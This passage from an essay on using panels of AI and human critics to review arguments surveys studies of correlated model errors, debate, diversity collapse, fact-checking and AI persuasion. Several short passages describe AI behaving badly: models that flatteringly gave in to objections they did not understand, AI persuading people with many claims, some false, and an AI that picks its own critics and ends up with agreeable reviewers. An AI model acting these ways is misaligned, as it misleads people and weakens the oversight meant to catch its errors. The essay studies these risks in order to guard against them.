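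The outsider clearly helped, but it may have helped because it was better at maths rather than because it was different. Nilayam and colleagues did not match the two models for ability. They could have separated these explanations by adding a stronger Llama model to one panel and an equally strong outsider to another. The effect was smaller in their other tests. When gpt-oss-120b joined two copies of GPT-4.1, the share of changes that led to a wrong answer fell from 74% to 59%. When a small Gemma model joined two copies of an even smaller Llama model on school maths, that share fell from 84% to 75%.

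Ferreira and colleagues also found that when most of a team was wrong in the first round, mixed teams corrected the error 63.7% of the time and same-model teams 42.9% of the time. This could mean that models respond better to arguments from a different model. Or the mixed teams' mistakes may have been easier to correct, since the minority in a mixed team may have been its strongest member. A same-model team has no stronger member, and when most of its copies are wrong, the question is probably hard for that model.

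### What critics should show each other

Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) argue in *The Interaction Tax* that mixed teams lose their advantage when the models read each other's complete solutions. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on eleven optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through 100 cities. A program scored every solution, giving 0 to a trivial one and 1 to the best known. Each model alone failed to score on at least one problem, but a mixed team scored on all eleven.

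The researchers tested three ways of working together and compared each final score with the score from letting the models work separately and keeping the best solution. Exchanging solutions raised the average score of same-model teams by 0.01 to 0.05, but lowered the average score of mixed teams by 0.02 to 0.08, a loss that is the "interaction tax" of the title.

The evidence for it is weaker than the averages suggest, because much of it comes from one problem, Paul Erdős's problem of making a function overlap as little as possible with shifted copies of itself. GPT-4o always gave the same very simple answer, which happened to score well. A mixed team could keep this answer if its members worked separately, but might lose it if they exchanged solutions. Without this problem, the average effect is almost zero for both kinds of team in one of the three methods, in which a reviewer criticises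 a solution and another model revises it. In debate, however, mixed teams still did worse.

The Erdős problem also provides the clearest example of a team that improved and then got worse. The mixed team's score rose in the second round of debate, when the models had exchanged only criticisms, and fell in the third, after they had read each other's full solutions. Ann and colleagues think the models converged once they saw complete solutions, but their measurements don't show that debate made the solutions more alike. The drop they report in the average distance between solutions, from 0.315 to 0.229, comes from a method in which one model merges the proposals. Solutions in debates were still 0.312 apart, the same as separate solutions from a single model.

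Criticism helped mixed teams when faults were easy to find. In one problem, the models had to pack valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. All ten mixed debates produced a valid solution, compared with two of ten same-model debates. In another, they had to choose numbers from 1 to 100 so that no three were evenly spaced. None of the ten mixed debates produced a valid solution, compared with six of ten same-model debates. A plausible explanation is that adding up weights is easier than finding one evenly spaced triple among many numbers, but ten runs of each kind on each of two problems are too few to prove it.

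A critic can make a hard-to-find fault easy to check by saying exactly where it is. Once a critic points out that 10, 20 and 30 are evenly spaced, anyone can verify it. Similarly, the author of the argument about parents can check the objection "Your rule also counts against the intuition in step 5", but could do little with "the argument is biased". This is a reason for the ten reviewers to exchange specific objections before they exchange rewritten arguments. If each reviewer sends a complete new draft, the others may simply adopt the most polished one.

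### Different training and objectives

A developer who wants critics that differ more could train them herself. Singer and Garzino Demo suggest training one model mainly on legal texts and another on biology, or using different architectures, which they expect to make different kinds of errors. They give no measurements, and Kim and colleagues' data suggest that architecture is only one of several influences on shared errors.

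A developer could also change the critics' objective. Singer and Garzino Demo want to reward AI systems for pursuing ideas that others neglect, as scientists give extra credit to successful contrarians. A critic could earn a reward for each valid objection that the other critics missed. Somebody would have to decide which objections are valid, and another copy of the same model might reject the objections that the reward was meant to encourage. If nobody checked, the critic could earn rewards for unusual objections even if they were wrong.

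Critics may lose their differences if developers train new models on the output of old ones. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, studied this with groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 small models. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among the models in each group and trained each model on its share. The models then wrote new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided among them as their next training data. The researchers repeated this for ten rounds and measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text.

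A single model trained on all the text did best at first but deteriorated quickly. Over ten rounds, groups of four had the best average performance. Groups of sixteen began badly because each model had seen little text, but they improved. The single model deteriorated faster when models were larger or there was more data, which increased the advantage of having several.

Part of this benefit may come from less training rather than from diversity. A model with a sixteenth of the data trains less in each round, so it should move more slowly away from what it originally knew. Predicting Wikipedia is also very different from criticising an argument. The experiment is still relevant to any developer who plans to save a panel's conclusions by training the next model on them. If she trains all her critics on the same conclusions, they will learn the panel's mistakes along with its corrections, and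 no critic will be left that learned from anything else.

### A test of useful difference

A critic's difference from the others is useful only if it leads to valid objections that they would have missed. A simple test is to count these objections. In an invented example, critic A reviews 100 flawed arguments and finds the flaw in 60. A developer then tries two possible partners for A, a second copy of A and a weaker model.

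| Second critic | Flaws found | Already found by A | New flaws | Total with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of A | 58 | 54 | 4 | 64 |
| Weaker model | 45 | 25 | 20 | 80 |

The weaker model is the better partner by far. It finds half of the 40 flaws that A missed, and the copy finds a tenth of them. If the copy's successes were unrelated to A's, it would have found about 58% of those 40 flaws, or 23. The weaker model would have found 45% of them, or 18, so it does slightly better than an independent critic of the same ability. (This is a milder case of the critics with opposite weaknesses discussed earlier.)

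A critic that calls every argument flawed would get full marks on this test, so a critic should get credit only for identifying the flaw correctly. The developer should also mix in sound arguments to see how often each critic objects to them. Suppose there are 100 of these, and the copy objects to 10 and the weaker model to 40. The weaker model still makes fewer bad objections per new flaw, at two compared with the copy's two and a half. But somebody has to deal with every bad objection, so whether 16 additional flaws are worth 30 additional bad objections depends on how long it takes to dismiss a bad one.

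If the developer tries fifty possible partners and keeps the one that finds the most new flaws, she will partly be selecting for luck, so she should test the winner again on arguments she did not use to choose it. She should also repeat the test as models change, because a partner that once found 20 new flaws may find none after being trained on the same data as A.

### Flaws that nobody thought to plant

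We usually know that there are 100 flaws only because somebody planted them, and that person or model can plant only the kinds it recognises. If the AI system in the example about parents wrote the test, it would probably include conclusions that do not follow, false statistics and ambiguous words. It would not include a rule applied only to unwelcome intuitions, because it does not recognise this as a flaw. Its copies would then appear to be excellent critics.

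Such a test can even penalise the critic the developer most needs. If the system writes an argument that applies its rule unevenly and lists it among the sound ones, the test will count a critic's objection to that unevenness as false. Asking several people or models to write the test reduces this risk, but does not help with a blind spot they all share.

Developers could instead test a model on arguments that people accepted for some time and then refuted. The refutation should have appeared after the model's training data ends, so that the model cannot remember it. The developer gives the model the original argument and checks whether the model raises the later objection. Such a test uses real flaws that capable people missed, so nobody has to invent them.

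Edmund Gettier's 1963 paper is a famous example. Many philosophers had thought that knowledge is justified true belief, and Gettier persuaded most of them otherwise with two short counterexamples. A developer could train a model only on text written before 1963 and ask it to criticise the old definition. The test would be imperfect, because Bertrand Russell had described a similar case in 1948, of a man who learns the correct time from a stopped clock.

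Few refutations are as widely accepted as Gettier's, and philosophers still dispute most of the objections they raise against each other. Mathematics offers clearer cases, such as published proofs in which someone later found a gap. Recent examples are also a problem because an author may have used a language model to look for the objection, so the test would favour flaws that models can already find. The test also can't include flaws that everyone still misses. But a critic that finds many flaws people overlooked for years can probably find some that they are still overlooking.

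### Separate work and minority reports

A varied group can lose its variety because of how its members work together. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of copies of DeepSeek-V3 write research proposals on 20 topics. They gave the copies different roles and measured the variety of the 50 proposals on each topic with the Vendi score, which could be at most 50. Groups playing junior researchers with no leader scored highest, at 8.1, and groups playing experts from different fields scored lowest, at 4.6.

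Chen and colleagues' figures do not clearly support their conclusion that authority reduces variety. Groups led by a senior expert scored 6.9, compared with 5.6 for groups with no roles, and in groups where everyone had equal standing, senior personas produced more variety than junior ones. The transcripts are better evidence. In groups with a leader, about 61% of sessions included replies that opened by agreeing with or building on what someone else had said, and fewer than 1% included an open disagreement. Members also stayed close to the leader's opening remarks, though partly because the leader had assigned their topics.

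The expert groups' low score shows that giving critics different personas doesn't guarantee varied proposals. On neuroscience, the titles proposed by groups of a biologist, a computer scientist and a doctor repeatedly combined synaptic plasticity, modelling at multiple scales and clinical applications. Each group included different fields but combined them in much the same way as the other groups, so the proposals varied little from group to group. A language model did rate the expert groups' proposals slightly higher for quality than those of the junior groups, 8.5 compared with 7.9 out of 10.

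The copies' initial ideas varied most when they wrote them down before reading anyone else's. Splitting a group into subgroups kept serious criticism going for longer. Zollman's models of scientific communities give a similar reason for limiting communication, and Ferreira and colleagues found that nearly all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange of answers. It would therefore be reasonable for critics to write their reviews separately, exchange objections once, and stop unless somebody raises a new one. Singer and Garzino Demo would also have a second group review the finished work without knowing how the first group produced it.

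A panel also needs a rule for objections that few of its members accept. Li and colleagues examined 100 debates that ended in a wrong answer. In 17 of them, a correct answer appeared during the debate but was not selected. A minority report could have preserved it. The report would give the objection and the reasons for it, and would go to the final reader along with any reply. Neither the author nor the majority could delete it. Such a report would do little good in the 65 debates where the copies reinforced each other's mistakes, because there was no minority to write one.

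Too many minority reports become a burden. Fifty critics with three objections each would produce 150, and most would repeat one another. A model could group similar objections, but an unusual one may disappear in the process. For example, the complaint that the rule is applied unevenly could end up under "evolutionary arguments in ethics are controversial", which is a much more familiar and less damaging point. Each group should therefore keep the original wording of its objections. The panel could also refuse to reopen an objection it has already answered, unless the critic explains what is wrong with the answer.

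### Who chooses the critics?

The choice of which models, personas and documents to include can undo the rest of the procedure. If the AI system chooses its own critics, it will probably prefer those whose reviews it judges sensible. Goel and colleagues found that models gave higher marks to answers from models whose mistakes were similar to their own. A system that replaced its lowest-rated reviewers every month could end up with reviewers that agree with it, even if its goal was to get good criticism.

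A developer who chooses the critics has preferences too. She may include a utilitarian, a Kantian and an Aristotelian because her textbook covered them, and not think to include a Confucian, who might question the argument's assumption that family duties need any special defence. Where a reliable test can identify flaws, she can choose the critics that find the most new ones. In philosophy, she often has to judge for herself whether an objection reveals a new flaw, and her assumptions affect that judgment.

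The developer can at least avoid making every choice herself. Each existing critic could nominate a document or model that it considers important and the others have ignored. She could also fill two of the ten places at random from all available models that meet a low standard of competence, such as being able to restate an argument accurately. Random choice will often produce a useless critic, but it doesn't require anyone to know which assumption the panel has failed to question.

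## What human critics add

Even in a varied panel, all the AI models learned from what people wrote, so an obvious way to get a different kind of critic is to ask a person. People might notice errors that models miss, or know things from experience that nobody has written down. They might also have a stake in the outcome, or the standing to contest the panel's standards for judging arguments.

The claims about errors and experience concern accuracy, or how often the panel gets things right. Claims about legitimacy concern whether the people a decision affects have had a proper say in it. If people mattered only because they find errors, a model that perfectly predicted anyone's objections could replace them. But a government might cite the argument about parents to abolish tax relief for families. Parents could then complain that nobody had asked them, even if the government had read a flawless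 prediction of their objections.

Someone with a lot to lose may search harder for a mistake and may also have a right to be heard. The standing to contest standards matters mostly for legitimacy, although bad standards cause errors too.

### Errors that models miss

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that OpenAI trained to criticise code. The model found more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported some that did not exist. Teams of human reviewers and models found about as many bugs as the models did alone and reported fewer false ones. The people helped mainly by rejecting bad objections, and they may have less of this to do as models improve.

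People added more in a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI system search the web and judge whether each of 1,918 AI-written sentences was accurate. The system judged each sentence up to 50 times and gave its most common verdict as the final answer. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people recruited online. But on the 280 sentences where at most 62% of the system's verdicts agreed, the people were right 71.3% of the time and the system 60.5%. Using the people's verdicts for those sentences and the system's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. It rose to 91.3% when the people could also see the evidence the system had found.

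The gain may be slightly exaggerated. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences. Other human raters wrote the answer key, so any mistakes they shared with the participants would make the participants look more accurate than they were.

This way of dividing the work also keeps people from checking the system's blind spots. By these figures, the system made about 236 errors, and about 125 of them were on sentences where its verdicts mostly agreed and nobody checked them. If all ten copies approve the uneven use of the rule in the argument about parents, the same procedure would never show that argument to a person. A developer could also send people a random sample of the unanimous cases. These reviewers should not simply overrule the system, since on sentences where its verdicts mostly agreed, people were right about 82% of the time and the system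 about 92%, so they would have to give reasons that somebody could check.

Experts may also be better than models at judging how serious an error is. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. They did all the programming without help, but researchers who had written the original papers graded the results like conference submissions, scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

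One agent was trying to detect when new data differ too much from what a model can handle. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap". The agent's AI reviewer had made nearly the same criticism: the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not show that the approach had no advantage. But the reviewer listed this among many minor problems, and the agent gave them all similar weight, narrowing its claims and adding caveats when it needed a new idea.

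The AI reviewer never recommended either paper for acceptance, so it did detect that something was wrong. Kirgis and colleagues note that it might have rejected good papers too, since it was never given one. The human verdicts also have weaknesses, because the graders had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the papers, and were coauthors of the study. Researchers could test the value of an expert's sense of priority by giving one agent the full AI review and another only the three faults that an expert considers most serious, then comparing the revisions.

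### Experience that nobody wrote down

In *The Craft of Science with AI* (2026), a Data and Society panel discussion, Nicole Nelson, who studies laboratories, describes how people measure liquid with a pipette. A technician can see that one amount is smaller than the others, or hear the pipette draw in an air bubble. When a robot does the job, someone has to spot the bubble on a graph of pressure. Technicians learn such things through their eyes and hands and may never write them down. But people who have never held a pipette can also get the information from the pressure graph, and a model could presumably learn to read it.

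Nelson borrows a distinction from the sociologist Harry Collins. People with contributory expertise can do the work, while people with interactional expertise understand it well enough to talk about it. A language model may be able to discuss pipetting without being able to do it. The distinction is less useful in philosophy because much of the work there is talking.

Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, interviewed 21 professional philosophers in the United States. Three of them felt that serious philosophical inquiry requires some kind of subjectivity or lived experience, which they thought models lack. For example, a parent reading the argument about family duties might say that the author has misunderstood what it is like to love a child, because loving parents do not begin by comparing their child's claim with a stranger's. But a model could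 have learned this objection from what people have written about parenthood over thousands of years, or from Bernard Williams, who made a similar point about marriage. He wrote that a man who can save either his wife or a stranger has "one thought too many" if he stops to ask whether morality permits him to save his wife.

Unwritten experience is therefore more likely to help where few people have written about a subject, or where those who did had not lived through it. A developer can test whether it helps the same way she tests models, by checking whether people find new errors. She could ask parents for objections, remove those that a good panel of models also raised, and have someone judge whether the rest are valid. Even if the parents raised nothing new, their experience might still matter, because it could help them tell which familiar objection is the important one.

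### Having a stake

The philosophers complained mainly about the character of the 2024 models, which they found too neutral, passive and servile. One called them "cowardly". When a philosopher objected to an answer, the model apologised and changed its answer without seeming to understand the objection. The models did not ask questions of their own or seem to care what was true. Some of the philosophers had hardly used a language model before and tried GPT-4 during the interview.

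Some of these faults were not permanent. Kirgis and colleagues' agents proposed their own hypotheses and ran their own experiments, although they gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours. Models will also defend a position if asked. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), recent models argued for policies in text conversations and changed people's opinions more than champion debaters did. But the researchers assigned the models their positions, so the models would probably have defended the opposite just as well. Their persuasiveness makes them useful advocates, but it does not show that they would keep looking for a mistake because they thought it mattered.

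Some evidence suggests that people who care about a panel's output can keep it from becoming repetitive. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) studied Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents that people set up and guide. Over several weeks, the posts of 30,076 agents became less varied and slightly more like one another's, but a minority of agents stayed unusual. Their owners tended to value novelty, supply material from their own lives and interests, and change that material when the agent began to repeat itself. Owners of more typical agents also noticed the repetition but minded it less.

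Lai and colleagues interviewed only 11 owners, all of them men, and surveyed 53 more. They chose the agents by how novel their posts were, so they cannot say that the owners' habits caused the novelty. An interesting agent might also make its owner more attentive. The researchers measured novelty by how far a post's meaning lay from that of other posts, so nonsense could score well. They also describe an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues with 879 people and GPT-4o, in which AI-only networks became less diverse over time while mixed networks of people and AI stayed the most diverse. However, as with varied personas, a group that produces more ideas does not necessarily produce more good objections.

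A stake in the conclusion can also distort a critic's judgment. A father who has just paid for his daughter's education has a strong motive to find fault with the argument about parents, and he may well notice that its rule counts against only one side. But he may be just as quick to accept a bad argument for his own view. Other critics should judge his objection on its merits, but they should not exclude him for being biased, because the conclusion affects what others may demand of him.

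### Criticising the AI that does the judging

An AI critic applies standards that it learned or that a developer wrote down. In *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, the philosopher Carole Lee (2026) argues that scientists should criticise AI tools that evaluate research, including the purposes people use them for, rather than treat the tools as neutral judges.

Lee warns against a mistake called inference by false ascent. Someone designs a measure for one purpose, others describe it in more abstract terms, and the abstract description then seems to justify using it for something else. The journal impact factor, for example, began as a way for librarians to decide which journals to buy. People came to call it a measure of scientific impact and then used it to judge individual scientists.

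Her main example is a set of machine-learning models built to predict whether a study's result will replicate (be found again in a new study). Their developers trained them on 96 psychology studies that others had tried to replicate, using each replication team's verdict as the correct answer. The teams nearly always reported success if the new result was statistically significant in the same direction as the old one. They judged that 39% of the studies replicated, but when researchers combined the old and new data, 68% of the studies still had a significant effect in the original direction.

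An invented case shows how the two measures can conflict. A large study finds that a teaching method raises scores by 10 points, with a standard error of 4. A smaller replication also finds 10 points, but with a standard error of 6. The replication fails the usual test for significance, which requires an effect at least about twice its standard error. Combining the studies gives an effect of 10 points with a standard error of 3.3, which is stronger evidence than the first study alone. A model trained on the teams' verdicts would learn to count this replication as a failure.

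The developers said their models predict "replicability" and could improve confidence in findings. Lee objects that the teams' verdicts are the wrong measure for this purpose. More accurate models would not answer her objection, because accuracy here means agreement with those verdicts.

Someone could easily make the same mistake with philosophy. Suppose a developer trains a model to predict which papers philosophy journals accept and calls its output a score for argument quality. An AI system then uses the score to decide which conclusions to believe. The model may predict very well what referees like, but if they dislike arguments that rely on religious premises, the system will come to treat those premises as false.

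Lee proposes that scientists adopt a norm of scrutinising what each tool is for and how reliable it is for that purpose, with Longino's four norms governing the debate. She contrasts two views about who should choose the purposes. Julian Reiss, a philosopher of science, would leave the choice to the wider public when a measure informs policy, while Longino wants scientists to debate the goals of their own community. Reiss's view seems better for a tool that advises governments on family policy, because the people who must live with the policy should help decide its aims. But they should not decide by vote whether the argument about parents is valid.

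An AI model could also point out that a tool measures the wrong thing, and its criticism would be just as good. Human participation also matters because the standards govern what people will believe and do. But having the standing to criticise a standard does not guarantee any effect. Lee notes that scientists who build a reviewer on a closed commercial model can rewrite its instructions but cannot change the model itself. Their criticism will receive uptake only if the company chooses to respond.

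### Slow, fallible and partly alike

Careful human criticism is slow. The reviews in Kirgis and colleagues' study took days, which is one reason the study covered only two papers. If a review takes three days, an expert working 240 days a year can finish 80. Ten copies of an AI model could write more than 80 reviews in an afternoon, so people will be able to check only a small sample of what AI systems produce.

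People may also be worse critics than the models they are supposed to check, as the code reviewers were. In fact-checking, even a majority vote of people was less accurate overall than the AI system. The participants were not trained fact-checkers and rated about 25 sentences an hour, so experts with more time would probably have done better. In philosophy, it is hard to tell who the better critics are. A professor may have published widely on family duties because editors share her assumptions, and she would score well on a test based on her colleagues' opinions.

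Human and AI critics also share some weaknesses. The sentences that were hard for the fact-checking system were also harder for people, whose accuracy was 71% on those sentences and about 82% on the others. Models learn many of their opinions from human writing, which could easily be the source of the uneven rule in the argument about parents. Most people feel sure that suffering is bad, so a human reviewer may be even less willing than a copy to apply the rule to that intuition.

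Different people might make different exceptions to the rule. In Shi and Haupt's study, philosophers' survey answers varied more than the models' imitations of them, so a group of philosophers probably has some disagreements that a panel of copies would lack. But ten philosophers who studied in the same department may have few such disagreements.

### When everyone consults the same AI

People who differ at first may become more alike once they rely on the same AI. Under the formula for the effective number of critics, ten people whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about 5.3 independent critics. If they all read the same AI report first and the correlation rises to 0.6, they are equivalent to about 1.6. The AI would have to make each person considerably more accurate to compensate.

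These correlations are invented, but a simulation in *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (O’Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2025) shows how such a loss could affect research. It modelled 100 scientists who each made 20 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to use a tool or accept a hypothesis. The value of each choice depended on five others, so a choice that helped one scientist might hurt another. Scientists could change one choice at random, copy a more successful colleague or consult an AI, and kept only changes that helped.

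In one version, the AI suggested four of the choices made by one of the ten most successful scientists. Communities that used it improved quickly at first but became more alike and settled on worse solutions. A personalised AI tried all 16 combinations of those four choices and recommended the best one for the individual scientist. It did better if scientists used it rarely. When they used it often, communities in which only half of the scientists had access did best, because the scientists with AI found good solutions early and the others kept exploring after the AI stopped helping.

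The simulation suggests that some critics should work without AI, or at least without the same AI as everyone else. But it makes improvements too easy to recognise, because every simulated scientist can tell immediately whether a change has helped. Philosophers often cannot agree on this, so they might keep a bad suggestion or abandon a good idea.

Evidence from actual research is less direct. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received almost five times as many citations as those who did not. But samples of papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than samples of other papers, and later researchers who built on the AI papers engaged with one another 22% less.

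The 4.63% figure compares two kinds of paper, and fewer than 1% of the papers used AI, so it does not show that science as a whole has narrowed by that much. Scientists may also have chosen AI because they were already working on popular topics with plenty of data. Most of the AI was conventional machine learning, which finds patterns in measurements, so the result is weak evidence of what happens when researchers ask a chatbot to criticise their arguments. It does fit the simulation in one respect, since a tool may help each user and still leave the group exploring less.

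### Why giving in is not uptake

A person who argues with an AI critic may also lose her independence because the AI out-argues her. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the policies in advance and could earn bonuses. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a conversation about an unrelated subject did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

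The AI apparently won by saying more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across groups of humans and AI models, the average number of factual claims per conversation strongly predicted how persuasive a group was. The number of accurate claims predicted this less well, and people were hardly more likely to suspect lying when more of the claims were false.

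As with the copies, a person's change of mind in response to an AI is evidence that its reason was good only if a bad reason would have been less likely to convince her. Someone who gives in may seem to show the uptake that Longino asks for even if a bad reason would have convinced her just as easily. Suppose a reader concedes to 80% of the AI's good replies to her objections and 70% of its bad ones. If half of the replies are good, her concession raises the probability that a given reply is good only from 50% to 53%. If she conceded to only 20% of the bad replies, it would raise that probability to 80%.

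People may be harder to mislead in other settings. The participants were members of the public whose conversations lasted about 14 minutes, and the AI's advantage was smaller with people who knew more about the policy. A philosopher who spends a week on a reply might notice that most of the AI's twenty points are irrelevant. It is also reasonable to change one's mind after learning many new facts, provided they are true.

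The effects also faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Peirce thought inquiry should end in a lasting habit, and most of the change had not become one. But a panel may record its verdict and act on it the same afternoon, before the effect has faded.

### Conditions for useful participation

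People should record their judgment before they see the AI's view. Jain and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on AI advice if they first had to decide for themselves. A recorded judgment also lets the panel check later whether someone changed her mind, and it preserves an objection she might otherwise have dropped. After that, it may be better to show her the AI's evidence than its conclusions. The fact-checkers followed the AI too readily when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, but not when they saw only its search results and quotations. Even this evidence stopped helping once they had practised the task, so a panel should keep testing whether the assistance is useful.

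The developer should choose panel members whose assumptions differ. Before showing anyone the argument, she could ask candidates which intuitions they trust and what they think moral theories are for. She would learn more from a philosopher who defends natural attachments and a biologist who studies pain than from five experts who all accept the system's rule. She should also include some people who have to live with the conclusion, because they have a claim to be heard even if they are unlikely to find new errors.

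Human critics need time to investigate. They should be able to stop the exchange to check a source or ask a colleague, and the AI should have to put its most important reply first and keep it short. Slowing the AI removed its advantage over the debaters, but this does not show that people became better at recognising false claims, so someone still has to check the claims that the reply depends on. Since nobody can investigate everything, people should examine the cases where the models disagree and a random sample of those where they agree.

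The system must also answer objections, either by revising the argument or by explaining what is wrong with the objection. Adding a caveat should not count as an answer if the objection threatens the main conclusion. Human critics must answer the system's replies in the same way, or a stubborn person could block a sound argument forever. When a critic concedes, she should say which reason convinced her, and someone who has not read the exchange should judge that reason separately.

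Suppose a parent on such a panel writes, before seeing any AI report, that the system explains away her love for her children but never explains away its own concern about suffering. The system replies with two thousand words on the neuroscience of pain. She should be able to ask for the one difference that justifies explaining away one intuition and not the other, and take a week to think about the answer. If she is persuaded, another critic should receive only her objection and that answer, without being told that she accepted it.
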